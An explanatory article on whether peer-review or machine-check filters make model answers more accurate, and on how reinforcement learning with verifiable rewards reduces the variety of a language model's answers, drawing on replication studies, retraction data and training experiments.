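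A claim is *peer-reviewed* if it appears in a paper that other specialists assessed before a journal or conference published it. The claim remains peer-reviewed even if new evidence later overturns it. Reviewers also judge a paper as a whole, so their approval doesn't mean that anyone tested each sentence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Journal-only filter | Filter that runs a check |
|---|---|---|---|
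| True and published | A finding that other teams have confirmed | Keeps it | Keeps it, if someone can afford the check |
| True practical or local knowledge | A certain road floods after two days of rain | Removes it | Keeps it only if someone goes to look |
| True and very new | A proof posted last week in a form that a computer can check | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Published but false | A theorem with a mistaken proof | Keeps it | Removes it |
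| Published but outdated | A town's population in an article from 2010, given as today's | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Checkable without any review | The result of a long multiplication | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Value judgement | Journals should retract mistaken papers even when nobody cheated | Keeps it if a journal has printed it | Removes it, because no check applies |

### A true proof without a journal and a false one with a journal

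The new proof and the mistaken theorem both have real examples, and both concern the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in computer science. SAT involves a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names some switches and a position for each, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. In 3-SAT, each rule names three switches.

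With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows no faster than a constant multiple of

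$$\frac{n\,\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

multiplied by a much smaller factor that also depends on the number of rules.

As $n$ grows, the exponent falls below any fixed multiple of $n$, so the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. That proof gives a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH.

No journal could have reviewed the result by then. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead outside experts in studying it, according to 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a China Science Daily report. Impagliazzo, who joined the group, called the first version completely unreadable. The group planned review meetings online by the end of the year and in person in 2027. A filter that accepted only journal articles would have excluded the refutation throughout this period, while one that accepted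 machine-checked proofs would have included it from the first day. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and a month after the announcement Cook (2026) reported a further simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The journal-only filter would also have kept a paper that supports the opposite conclusion. In *SAT requires exhaustive search*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*, Xu and Zhou (2025) claimed a result stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. *Evaluating the Claims of “SAT Requires Exhaustive Search”* (Chavrimootoo, He and colleagues, 2023) had already identified a flaw in the main theorems of an earlier version. It also noted that the claimed bound would prove the "strong" form of ETH. OpenAI's result shows that form to be false.

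The published theorem also contradicted an algorithm that was more than twenty years old. The theorem says that problems with $n$ variables, each taking one of $d$ values, and constraints that each involve two variables need more than $d^{cn}$ time for every $c<1$. Allender (2025) points out in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* that Williams had already published a method that takes about $d^{0.8n}$ time. One of the paper's authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal, and the board members Allender knew in the field said they had not known of the paper. The editor-in-chief declined to retract it because there was no evidence of misconduct. The journal later printed a rebuttal, *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”* (Allender and Williams, 2026), so a system restricted to that journal could cite either side.

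Allender thought the journal should withdraw the paper. The editor could have accepted every mathematical point and still disagreed, because the mathematics doesn't settle whether a journal should retract a paper for error alone. A filter that keeps only checkable claims would remove both opinions.

### What a machine check leaves out

Requiring machine-checked proof would also remove true claims. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a short, well-known proof with a step so obvious that an earlier post on the proof hadn't mentioned it. The step is that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable time, yet stating and proving this in Lean is very complicated. The set of results with machine-checked proofs is growing quickly, though. Fortnow's example of an OpenAI result without a Lean proof got one between the post's first draft and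 its publication.

A program also checks only the formal statement someone gives it, which might not be the theorem they had in mind, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found that it states the result correctly.

Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (called rules here), far more than any computer can hold. An engineer who asks whether SAT needs exhaustive search may want to know about real programs, and a true, machine-checked answer could mislead them.

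In older papers, researchers proved many statements of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Those statements are still true, but they no longer give a reason to believe that the problems are hard, though Fortnow notes that they may be hard anyway. An answer that cites one of these papers as evidence of hardness can be out of date even if it quotes the paper accurately.

### When a proxy raises accuracy

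Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's answers is true, and that a filter passes a share $s$ of the true answers and a share $f$ of the false ones. Out of all the answers, $ts$ are true and pass, and $(1-t)f$ are false and pass. The accuracy of what remains is

$$t'=\frac{ts}{ts+(1-t)f}.$$

Comparing true answers with false ones gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'}=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{s}{f}.$$

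The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is true by $s/f$, so accuracy rises only if $s$ is larger than $f$. With $t=0.65$ and $s=f=0.5$, accuracy stays at 65% and the filter removes half of the answers. With $s=0.4$ and $f=0.6$, accuracy falls to 55%.

Both rates are specific to one model's answers to one kind of question, so an operator can't infer them from the general reputation of journals. The operator can estimate them by asking experts to mark a sample of answers and counting how many true and false ones pass. In the five-answer example, $s$ was 0.77 and $f$ was 0.29.

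The same filter becomes harder to justify as models improve. If 95% of answers are already true, it raises accuracy to 98%. Out of every 100 answers, it removes about 22 true ones and fewer than four false ones.

### How reliable published claims are

The argument for a peer-review filter has three premises: that published claims are more often true than what the model would otherwise say, that the filter can recognise them, and that the errors it removes outweigh the true claims it loses.

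Peer review catches some errors. In 2026 a referee found a gap in a lemma in a paper on a preprint server for complexity theory. All of the paper's results relied on that lemma, so the authors withdrew the paper with a *Retraction Note* (2026). But peer review depends on skilled, patient referees, and Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) says that mathematics has few who are willing to check long, specialised proofs carefully.

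In fields that work with data, researchers can test published claims by repeating the studies. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) did this for 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that measure, 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. Most of the new studies could easily have detected an effect of the original size, so small samples explain few of the failures. The New York Times (2026) reports similar results from earlier projects, in which replications matched the original results for 39% of 100 psychology papers and fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments.

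These percentages don't measure how many published claims are true, because a replication can fail if it was badly designed or differed from the original in a way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues also applied thirteen definitions of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the definition. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a paper can be right that an effect exists but badly wrong about its size.

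Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone can check a paper either. The replications were part of SCORE, a US-funded programme with 865 researchers, which also tried to repeat published analyses using the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data was available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed. For the 143 papers they could test, the researchers reproduced the reported result at least approximately in 74% of cases and precisely in 54%.

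These figures don't settle the first premise, which compares published work with a model's other answers, because the projects tested only published work. A source that is right half of the time would be an improvement if the model's other answers about social science were right 30% of the time, but not if they were right 80% of the time.

Publication bias can even make $s$ smaller than $f$. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real. Their studies detect 80% of the real effects and falsely detect 5% of the other 900.

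| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is real | 80 (correct) | 20 (wrong) |
| No effect | 45 (wrong) | 855 (correct) |

Across all the studies, 935 of 1,000 results are correct. If journals publish only the positive results, 80 of the 125 published results are correct, or 64%. A filter that keeps only results published in journals would then keep 9% of the correct results and 69% of the wrong ones. Most of the results it removes would be correct findings that something has no effect.

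Real journals print some negative results, so this is an extreme case, but the bias is still strong. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the claims were statistically significant. A journal-only filter is therefore likely to do worst on questions whose true answer is "it makes no difference".

Fraud adds false claims that careful statistics would not remove. *Paper mills* are businesses that mass-produce and sell low-quality or invented research papers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific articles as a whole. They acknowledge that better detection could account for some of the growth. In cancer research, a machine-learning tool flagged about 1% of studies from the early 2000s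 and more than 16% of those from 2022, according to Biocompare's *Machine Learning Tool Exposes Paper Mill Activity in Cancer Research*. A flag doesn't confirm fraud, but it gives an expert reason to check the study.

Retraction rates vary greatly between neighbouring subjects. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of RNA research and found that about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 were retracted, while the rate peaked at around 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer. An operator who relied on a single figure for "peer-reviewed biology" when deciding what to accept would miss that difference.

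### Whether a filter can recognise a sound paper

A program can look up whether a journal published a paper. It is harder to check whether the paper's findings still hold, and retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, give only partial help. Earlier studies put the retraction rate at between 0.02% and 0.08% of papers, and the annual rate passed 0.2% in 2022, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025). Even at that higher rate, removing every retracted paper would exclude far fewer papers than the failure rates in the replication projects would suggest are unreliable.

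Journals also leave many unsound papers unretracted. Richardson and colleagues studied 2,213 articles containing images that also appeared in other articles, which implies that the studies did not happen as described. Journals had retracted only 34% of these articles. In April 2026 the managing editor of Retraction Watch, which keeps a database of withdrawn papers, testified to a US congressional subcommittee that the rising retraction rate is a sign of progress, but that retractions are still too slow and too rare.

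Language models have failed to flag even papers that journals have withdrawn. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025) reports a test of ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect articles. The model assessed the quality of each article 30 times, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. It gave 190 of the articles relatively high scores. The model was small and is now old. Because it was asked to judge quality, the test shows only that it didn't volunteer a warning, though an ordinary reader would need one.

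Asking a chatbot whether a paper has been retracted is not a reliable check. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 much-cited retracted papers by one researcher, and asked which had been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots were unreliable and gave different results for the same prompt. A model may have learned a paper's contents before the journal retracted it, and the original text would not show the retraction.

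Looking up each reference in a current database avoids this problem. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses Retraction Watch's data to flag retracted studies in its collection of trial reports. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports that Cochrane extended the process to its own reviews and found scores of retracted papers in them. It also describes a study in which retractions and other editorial notices did not change how often researchers cited a paper. A scorer that gives much-cited papers higher scores could therefore rank a retracted paper highly.

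No comparable database exists for the much larger group of papers that are wrong but haven't been retracted. SCORE tried to predict which findings would replicate. The best measures from two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, but none of three automated systems was consistently effective. Experts evidently know more about a paper's reliability than can be inferred from its publication, and a filter that checks only for a journal's name doesn't use that knowledge.

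### Citations that exist, support a claim and still mislead

Many systems show a source beside each claim, but these citations can fail in several ways. The source may not exist, it may exist without supporting the claim, or it may support the claim while most other evidence contradicts it.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, tested whether the sources that models cite exist. They asked three small models to support or refute political statements using ten named news outlets, with headlines, then searched a news database for each headline. They found no similar headline for 97% of the complete citations from GPT-4o mini, 94% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash and 99% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The search returned only ten results per headline, so it could have missed some real articles. The models also date from 2024 and worked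 from prompts alone, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems that fetch pages before answering. They do show that a model told to use reputable sources can name reputable outlets but cite articles that don't exist.

An earlier system, GopherCite, removed that kind of failure and exposed the others. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model to give a quotation with every answer. The system sent the question to Google Search, wrote many candidate answers from the results, and returned the one a scoring model rated highest. While the model was writing a quotation, the program could use a form of token masking to restrict it to exact passages from the source.

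Human raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning that the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". On a set of factual questions, 80% of the answers met both standards. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, 90% of its remaining answers met both.

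These percentages measure support, which Menick and colleagues stress is different from truth. They also tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models, and found that it could give false answers with supporting evidence. GopherCite passed on documents from the search engine regardless of source, so some of the evidence could be untrustworthy. An *allowlist*, a list of approved sources, would exclude the least trustworthy pages, but the models could still select misleading evidence from authoritative collections.

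The design made selective quotation easy. The model wrote its answer first and then picked a quotation to fit it, and nothing in the training ensured that the quotation was the reason for the answer. Suppose researchers run 20 sound trials of a useless treatment, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one trial looks positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If one does, a system that needs only one supporting quotation can find a real one in a respectable journal. A rater who sees only that quotation may reasonably find it convincing, and would have to look at the other 19 trials to catch the error.

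Menick and colleagues concluded that future systems would have to judge how trustworthy a source is and qualify their answers more carefully. They also suggested exploring debate as a way to train models not to choose misleading quotations.

### When an imperfect filter is still worth using

A defender of the peer-review filter can accept all of this and reply that the alternative is a model with no filter, which also makes mistakes. The reply is sound when $s$ is larger than $f$ and wrong answers are costly enough. To see how costly, give a true answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a false answer a value of $-c$. If a rejected answer leaves the user with nothing, the filter beats both the unfiltered model and complete silence when

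$$\frac{t(1-s)}{(1-t)(1-f)}<c<\frac{ts}{(1-t)f}.$$

Below the lower limit, the filter loses more by removing true answers than it gains by removing errors. Above the upper limit, even the answers that pass the filter do more harm than good. The filter is useful between the two limits, but this range exists only if $s$ is larger than $f$, which is also the condition for the filter to improve accuracy.

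With the rates and accuracy from the five-answer example, the filter is the best choice if a false answer does between 0.6 and 5 times as much harm as a true one does good. If the model is already right 95% of the time, that range becomes about 6 to 51 times. The same filter could then suit questions about drug doses but not questions about gardening.

If a system generates a new draft after each rejection, the user still gets an answer whenever some draft passes. The main drawback is then a narrower range of answers, because true but unpublished ones never appear. The narrowing is greatest for practical and local questions, which journals rarely cover, and for subjects where the newest results matter most.

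The defender also assumes that the model's errors differ from those in the journals. A model learns partly from published papers, so it may repeat their errors, and a filter that checks answers against the same papers will confirm them. An operator who estimates $f$ from errors experts invented for a test could get a low figure that doesn't apply to the errors the model actually makes.

A filter could accept any claim that has published support or passes a direct check, such as a machine-checked proof. In October 2026 that rule would have accepted the refutation of ETH. It would still have accepted Xu and Zhou's theorem, unless the operator also rejected published claims that a checked proof contradicts.

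## Training a model to prefer accepted answers

A developer can run the check during training instead of discarding failed answers one by one, so that the model's first draft passes more often. The trained model then works without the checker, so it can still give an answer the checker would have rejected.

This kind of training has made models much more accurate, but it also tends to make their answers more alike. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of the lost variety was errors.

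### Learning from a pass/fail check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses a set of problems and a program that can tell whether an answer is correct. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The checker scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
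4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Each answer's score is its result, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, minus the group's average. If one answer in a group of four passes, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. If all four pass or all four fail, every score is zero and the scores do not change the model. This scoring is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method that also limits how far a single update can move the model.

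Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write $q$ for the model in training, $p$ for the base model and $a(y)$ for the checker's score. The developer then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[a(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The best possible result is the softly reweighted distribution $p_\beta$. Putting $p_\beta$ into the definition of KL divergence gives

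$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)=\ln Z(\beta)-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[a(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

The bracketed expression is the developer's objective, and $Z(\beta)$ depends only on the base model and the checker. Raising the objective therefore reduces this divergence between the model and $p_\beta$. Kruszewski and colleagues use this argument, which they take from Korbak and colleagues, to explain the loss of variety.

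The equation no longer applies when developers set $\beta$ to zero, as some do.

### Reverse and forward KL

The divergence in that equation is the *reverse KL*, which averages over the answers that the model in training gives. *Forward KL* swaps the two distributions and averages over the answers in the target. Reverse KL therefore adds only a small penalty when the model stops giving a good answer, whereas forward KL adds a large one. Reverse KL penalizes bad answers heavily, while forward KL penalizes them only to the extent that they take probability away from good ones.

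Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, of which a checker accepts the first and the third. The base model gives all three almost the same probability, so the exact filter would give the two accepted answers 50% each.

| Model | Good answer | Bad answer | Other good answer | Forward KL to the target | Nearly reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.42 | 34.1 |
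| Uneven | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| Very uneven | 1% | 10% | 89% | 1.67 | 10.6 |

Both measures belong to a family of divergences with one parameter, $\alpha$, which gives forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. The last column uses 0.99 because reverse KL is infinite for any model that can give an answer the target excludes. The untrained model is closest to the target under forward KL, although a third of its answers are wrong. It is furthest from the target at $\alpha = 0.99$. At that setting, the very uneven model scores almost as well as the uneven one, even though the very uneven model has nearly stopped giving one of the correct answers.

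A developer can minimise forward KL through *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which means drawing answers from the base model, keeping those that pass and training the model to predict them. This preserves only the variety present in the training data, so the model can lose rare answers that a limited sample misses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simplified model whose answers form several clusters, that forward-KL training on data from only some clusters drives the probability of the others to zero.

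### Why common correct answers gain most

In practice, training has to use sampled answers, which favours answers that were already common. Gai and colleagues call this *selection bias*. They prove that, of two correct answers, the one with the higher probability before training is at least as likely as the other to gain probability from it.

If a model samples answers in groups of four, a correct answer with a base probability of 40% appears in 87% of groups, and one with a base probability of 2% appears in 8%. When only the common answer appears, training raises its probability and lowers that of the rare one, even though both are correct, because probabilities must sum to 1. The proof covers a single round of sampling. In practice, the next round samples from the updated model, which is even less likely to produce the rare answer.

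### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested how much the choice of divergence matters for theorem proving, where a correct answer is a proof that the Lean program accepts. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open seven-billion-parameter model. They held back 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing and trained the model on the rest for 200 steps, with four attempts at each of 128 problems per step. They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

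Their own method, α-DPG, aims at the exact filter and lets the developer choose $\alpha$. Apart from a constant, the credit for a correct proof is

$$\left(\frac{\text{probability in the target}}{\text{current probability}}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

A correct proof whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its target gets 5.6 times the normal credit at $\alpha=0.25$, which helps raise its probability again. At $\alpha=0.999$, it gets almost the same credit as any other correct proof. The researchers capped the credit because very rare proofs made training unstable when $\alpha$ was low.

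| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty ($\beta=0.1$) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Direct training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

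Training with GRPO raised the model's chance of proving a theorem on the first attempt by almost 15 percentage points, but the base model was ahead once both had 16 attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 173 of the 200 problems and the trained model solved 162. The trained model therefore failed all 256 attempts on at least 11 problems that the base model solved. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

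The $\alpha$ setting controls this trade-off. At 0.999, the results resemble GRPO's. At 0.25, the first-attempt gain is less than half as large, but only three problems that the base model had solved became unsolvable. The model solved 177 problems in all, so it must also have solved seven that the base model had not. This net gain of four is weak evidence that coverage improved, since a second set of 256 attempts by the base model would probably also solve some new problems and miss some it had solved before. The gap of 14 problems between the 0.25 and 0.999 settings is stronger evidence of a difference in coverage.

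The proofs also used fewer existing results. Based on the entropy figures, the effective number of lemmas and theorems used per problem was about 63 for the base model, 48 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 13 for GRPO.

### Whether the target or the training is at fault

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered target is sound and that the loss of range comes from the divergence used to train the model toward it. A real model can't match the target perfectly, and it reaches the lowest reverse KL by giving up some of the correct answers.

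*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation. No setting of the model's parameters exactly reproduces the filtered distribution. As $\beta$ shrinks, training pushes the model towards distributions that it can represent and whose answers pass the checker, and these tend to put nearly all of the probability on one answer. The prediction is qualitative and includes no estimate of how small $\beta$ must be for this to happen.

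In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the collapse follows from optimising the objective correctly, because with a weak penalty and equal rewards the target is itself concentrated on few answers. If two answers are both correct but the base model gives one a thousand times as often as the other, the target keeps that ratio at every value of $\beta$, so even a perfectly trained model would almost never give the second answer. Their remedy, MARA, rescales the rewards so that the target gives every high-reward answer a substantial probability.

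The two groups partly use different standards for variety. Kruszewski and colleagues count it as preserved if correct answers keep their original odds, while GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a real chance of appearing. A target can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

These papers also use "forward KL" for different things. Kruszewski and colleagues minimise the distance between the model and the *filtered target*. GX-Chen and colleagues use forward and reverse KL as penalties for moving away from the *base model*, and find that both penalties fail when used naively and work with MARA. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse penalty gave better results than a forward one when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, and suggests that the forward penalty kept the answers more random than mathematics needs. Neither finding shows that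 forward KL to the filtered target would fail.

Rejection sampling can separate the two explanations because it draws from the filtered target without any training. A researcher could collect correct answers from the base model and the same number from the trained model, then compare their variety. If the two sets are equally varied, training has reached its target, and only a different target would widen the range. If the trained model's set is less varied, training has not reached its target, and a different divergence might help.

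The Lean results already favour Kruszewski and colleagues on one point. The filtered target can't be the reason that some problems became unsolvable, because it gives a correct proof every time on every problem that the base model can solve. The runs at 0.25 and 0.999 also shared a target and differed only in the divergence. GRPO's loss of coverage is weaker evidence against reverse KL, because that run had no KL penalty and so wasn't minimising reverse KL to any target. Coverage recovered when the researchers added a strong penalty.

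Neither view separates the effect of where training ends from the effect of how it gets there. Raising $\alpha$ gradually during training, as Kruszewski and colleagues suggest, could help separate the two. If the finished model kept more variety than one trained at the high value throughout, the route would matter. If it kept no more, the loss of variety would more likely come from limits on what the model can represent.

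### Lost variety on unsolved questions

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that training reduces the variety of a model's answers on unsolved problems as well as solved ones. Losing wrong answers to a problem the model has already solved does no harm, but trying different wrong answers to an unsolved problem is how it eventually finds the right one.

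One study treated a whole training run as one long series of attempts. For two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, it kept a running count of the questions solved and the different final answers tried, then compared both counts with those from the same number of attempts by the base model. The training run solved questions faster at first, but it later slowed down and ended with fewer solved than the base model.

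During training, the model tried fewer different answers than the base model, even on questions it had never solved. This change must have come from training on other questions, because a group in which every answer is wrong produces no reward signal. Song and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses one set of parameters for every question, so when it learns to concentrate its answers on solved questions, it does the same on unsolved ones. This could also be why the Lean prover could no longer solve some problems that it had once been able to solve.

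Song and colleagues estimated the KL penalty in the common way, which they note in effect minimises forward KL from the base model. Variety still fell in their experiment, so replacing a reverse penalty with a forward one is unlikely to be enough to preserve it.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of post-training, and much of the variety in a model's answers may be gone before it starts. Karouzos and colleagues could measure this because the developer of Olmo 3, an open family of models, released a copy after each stage. They tested 13 versions, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

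The Think and Instruct model lines went through the same three stages: *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from examples from a wider range of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

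| Line | Change at fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over the tasks. Variety here is the average distance between pairs of answers. This measure did poorly in the comparison by Su and colleagues, but the Vendi score, another measure of variety, also fell, from about 3.4 to 1.8.

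Fine-tuning did the most damage in both full lines, although it minimises forward KL. The result on clusters explains how this can happen. Fine-tuning trains the model to match the example answers, so a model that faithfully copies two teachers will lose whatever neither of them wrote. The different losses in the two lines fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the data also differed in other ways. For instance, the Instruct examples left out the step-by-step reasoning.

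RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can leave most of the variety intact even without a penalty, but its training also did much less to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its versions were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Since training changed the model so little, it is unsurprising that most of the variety remained.

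Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether the reasoning was narrowing the answers. On mathematics, this did not restore variety, and it lowered accuracy by 18 to 32 points. On summaries, the answers became about twice as varied, but a grading model rated them much lower. For newspaper articles, the share of summaries it rated above a reference fell from 98% to 50%.

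### How much of the loss was error

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that the apparent collapse in variety after post-training is just the removal of poor answers, which had made the base model look varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues compared the spread of all answers with that of the correct ones on six tasks. The table gives the share of the loss in spread that came from narrowing among correct answers.

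| Task | Narrowing, as reported | Narrowing in the finished Think and Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 95% and 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 70–71% and 60–70% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 65% and 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The middle column gives the researchers' stated shares. The last column applies their method to the figures they list for the two finished models, which gives mostly higher shares. The difference matters most for MBPP, where the choice of column determines whether most of the loss counts as error or narrowing. A separate measure of program structure also suggests narrowing on that task, with the average difference between correct programs falling from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct.

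The quality-control argument therefore holds for HumanEval, where the base model's varied programs were nearly all wrong, but not for mathematics, where more than half of the lost variety was among correct answers. IFEval looks like the clearest case against the argument, though some of the narrowing in the table could be the removal of bad writing. The test checks only whether a response follows instructions such as a required format, so a badly written response can count as correct.

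Losing a large share of a model's variety may also not matter much if it had little to begin with. On GSM8K, the base model's correct solutions amounted to only about 1.7 effective answers, compared with 1.3 for Think. All the models found the right result at least once in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of the problems. The trained models lost different ways of reaching the same result, which won't matter to a user who wants only the result.

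The gains in quality were large. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 45% to about 80%, and on MBPP from 24% to 44% for Think and 38% for Instruct. Where no program could check the answers, a grading model compared them with the base model's. It chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, although the number of effective answers for stories had fallen from about 6.9 to 2.6. Each story can be better than before even if a collection of them has become repetitive.

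The loss of variety is harder to excuse on questions of value. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, both finished models lost 78% of the base model's variety. No checker can determine which of those answers were errors, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing errors and how much from narrowing the range of views. Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or just inconsistency.

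### When the most common answer is wrong

Variety also affects *majority voting*, in which a program draws several answers and returns the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%, because near-identical answers provide little independent evidence.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the models converging on the misconception, so that concentration amplifies the error. But the base model's accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so voting can lower accuracy without any collapse from post-training. Post-training did make correct answers harder to find. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, and the finished models did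 so on fewer than 20%.

### Remedies

In the Lean experiment, a stronger KL penalty and a lower $\alpha$ both preserved coverage but lost most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. A bonus for unlikely correct proofs was a better compromise, keeping pass@256 within half a point of the base model's and raising first-attempt accuracy by over 12 points, compared with roughly 15 for GRPO. Training directly on pass@k barely improved first-attempt accuracy.

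Gai and colleagues correct the bias towards common answers with *differential smoothing*, which gives each correct answer a bonus and each wrong answer a penalty. Both are larger for less likely answers. The penalty discourages the model from making a wider range of mistakes. On five mathematics tests, pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher.

They also compared both methods with the untrained model over thousands of attempts:

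| Attempts | GRPO compared with base | Differential smoothing compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 3,072 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

The base model needed more than 2,000 attempts to overtake the GRPO-trained model here, compared with at most 16 in the Lean experiment. Whether the lost coverage matters therefore depends on the task and on how many attempts a user can run.

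A simpler remedy is to reward randomness in all answers, right or wrong. Gai and colleagues found that this *entropy bonus* helps only when a problem has many correct solutions. It lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 solutions, and by 6% on mathematics problems, which had 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model found an average of 15.7 ways to reach the required number.

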